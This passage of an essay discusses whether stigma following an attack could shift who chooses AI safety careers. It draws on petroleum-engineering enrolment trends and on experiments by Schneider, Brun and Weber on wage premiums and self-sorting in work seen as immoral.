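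Students' surroundings may influence whether they choose petroleum engineering. The petroleum programme at the University of Texas Permian Basin, in the oil country of west Texas, has overtaken the University of Oklahoma's in size, and it recruits heavily among people who grew up around the oil business. This fits the stigma explanation, because their neighbours are unlikely to disapprove of the work, but these students can also see that jobs are available nearby. Neither Heinze's figures nor ORISE's include students' moral views, so they cannot show whether the students with the strongest moral concerns were the ones who left.

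Students in several countries have also campaigned to keep fossil-fuel recruiters off campus. No study described here measures whether these campaigns changed anyone's choice of career. The steepest American drops in student numbers followed the oil price crash and came before the campaigns, so the campaigns can't have caused them.

### Pay and sorting in work that people think immoral

Experiments can hold the job constant and change only how immoral it seems. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, start from a simple model in which a worker accepts a job if

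*w* − *c* − *θI* ≥ *u*

Here *w* is the wage, *c* is the effort the job takes, *I* is how immoral people think the job is, *θ* is how much the worker minds doing immoral work, and *u* is the value of the worker's best alternative. If *I* rises, the workers with the highest *θ* refuse the job first. Employers then have to raise the wage, and the workers who mind least collect the extra pay.

The researchers first looked in Switzerland for extra pay in industries seen as immoral. They asked students and a broadly representative sample of 303 adults to rate how immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with wages from a national survey. Using the adults' ratings, a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived immorality was associated with 9.1% higher hourly pay, after adjusting for differences such as workers' age and experience. Using the students' ratings, the figure was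 7.4% for the same industries and 14.8% for another set. These results are only suggestive, because industries such as tobacco or banking may pay well for reasons the researchers could not observe.

The laboratory evidence is stronger. In the first experiment, 240 people first did a task in which they could lie for money at the expense of a UNICEF donation for malaria treatment. The researchers classed the 27.5% who did so as less concerned with morality. Participants then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for work advising a stranger. Some groups had to give honest advice, while the others had to recommend the one option out of ten that would leave the stranger with nothing and deprive a child of a malaria treatment.

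Nearly everybody asked for work when the advice was honest, and the two types behaved alike. When the advice was harmful, 90.6% of the less concerned people asked for work in a typical round, compared with 61.6% of the more concerned. The average wage for harmful advice was 2.58 Swiss francs higher than the roughly 3 francs paid for honest advice, and the gap did not close with experience.

Participants who refused might only have wanted to prevent harm, so in a second experiment, with 354 people, computer workers filled any job that people refused. The harmful job involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. Refusing it prevented no harm, but someone who took it could pay a little to reduce the harm. Morally concerned people were still more likely to refuse, and the less concerned were 21.5 percentage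 points more likely to end up doing the job. One participant gave up substantial earnings by leaving, although this would not change the donations.

Surprisingly, people who did the harmful work paid to reduce the damage about 34% of the time, twice as often as people in a comparable beneficial job paid to increase the benefit. Schneider and colleagues speculate that higher wages made generosity easier to afford, or that people wanted to make up for what they were doing. The result is a reason not to assume that a stigmatised field ends up with people who behave badly.

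The closest evidence on students' real career plans comes from a questionnaire that participants in the first experiment completed some days beforehand. They rated their willingness to work in 20 industries and for 26 well-known companies before they had seen any mention of morality. Those who later lied for money were more willing than the others to work in industries and companies that a separate group had rated immoral, but the two groups differed little on neutral ones. This split by moral concern would point to stigma, though it appears in stated preferences, not enrolment. Employers' complaints are also consistent with stigma. Recruiters said Facebook struggled to hire after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, and tobacco companies have warned shareholders that their image makes recruitment harder.

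### Which students might leave AI safety

After an attack, stigma could therefore change who enters AI safety as well as how many people do. The experiments support part of this, but they concern work that is itself harmful. A student who tests language models for dangerous behaviour harms nobody and probably thinks the work is good, so they would have no moral distaste to overcome and would worry mainly about what other people think.

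The experiments are weaker evidence about that worry. Participants saw each other's photographs and could see who had taken which job, but they were mostly strangers who would probably never meet again, so their reluctance presumably came more from conscience than from concern for their reputation. Cautious students would probably leave AI safety first, but they aren't necessarily the most scrupulous, and a researcher who doesn't mind being unpopular may be more willing to publish results that an AI company dislikes.

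Schneider and colleagues assume that everyone's best alternative is worth the same, but AI safety recruits' alternatives differ greatly in value. Suppose two students each value a place in the field at $150,000 a year, counting both salary and satisfaction, and stigma lowers that to $130,000. A student with a mainstream machine learning offer worth $140,000 will now leave, while one whose best alternative is worth $100,000 will stay. If this is how students decide, the field would lose some of its strongest technical recruits first, even if stigma affected all recruits equally.

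There are reasons to doubt this hypothesis. A very good machine learning student can probably find work after a few years in an unpopular field, so stigma may hurt that student less than a weaker one. Many strong students also turn down better-paid work already because they think AI is dangerous, and an attack wouldn't change that belief. Others might take a safety job at an AI company, where they would still do the research, but not for a nonprofit.

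Degree names could hide some of this movement. Nearly half the respondents to a survey of petroleum engineering faculty thought departments should consider changing their name, and Miskimins says oil companies are filling vacancies with engineers from other disciplines. Some students now take a different engineering degree with a minor in petroleum. A count of petroleum majors therefore exaggerates how many people the industry has lost. A fall in applications to programmes with "AI safety" in the title could likewise overstate the loss of recruits if students were choosing to work on the same problems in ordinary machine learning doctorates.

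Groups that kept the name might have to offer higher salaries. If stigma raised salaries by 9%, as in the Swiss comparison, the same payroll would cover about 8% fewer people. AI safety groups would probably need to pay a smaller premium than industries such as tobacco and weapons. But nonprofits already compete for staff with AI companies that can outbid them, so if they had to pay even a small premium, they could lose some of the people they most want to hire.
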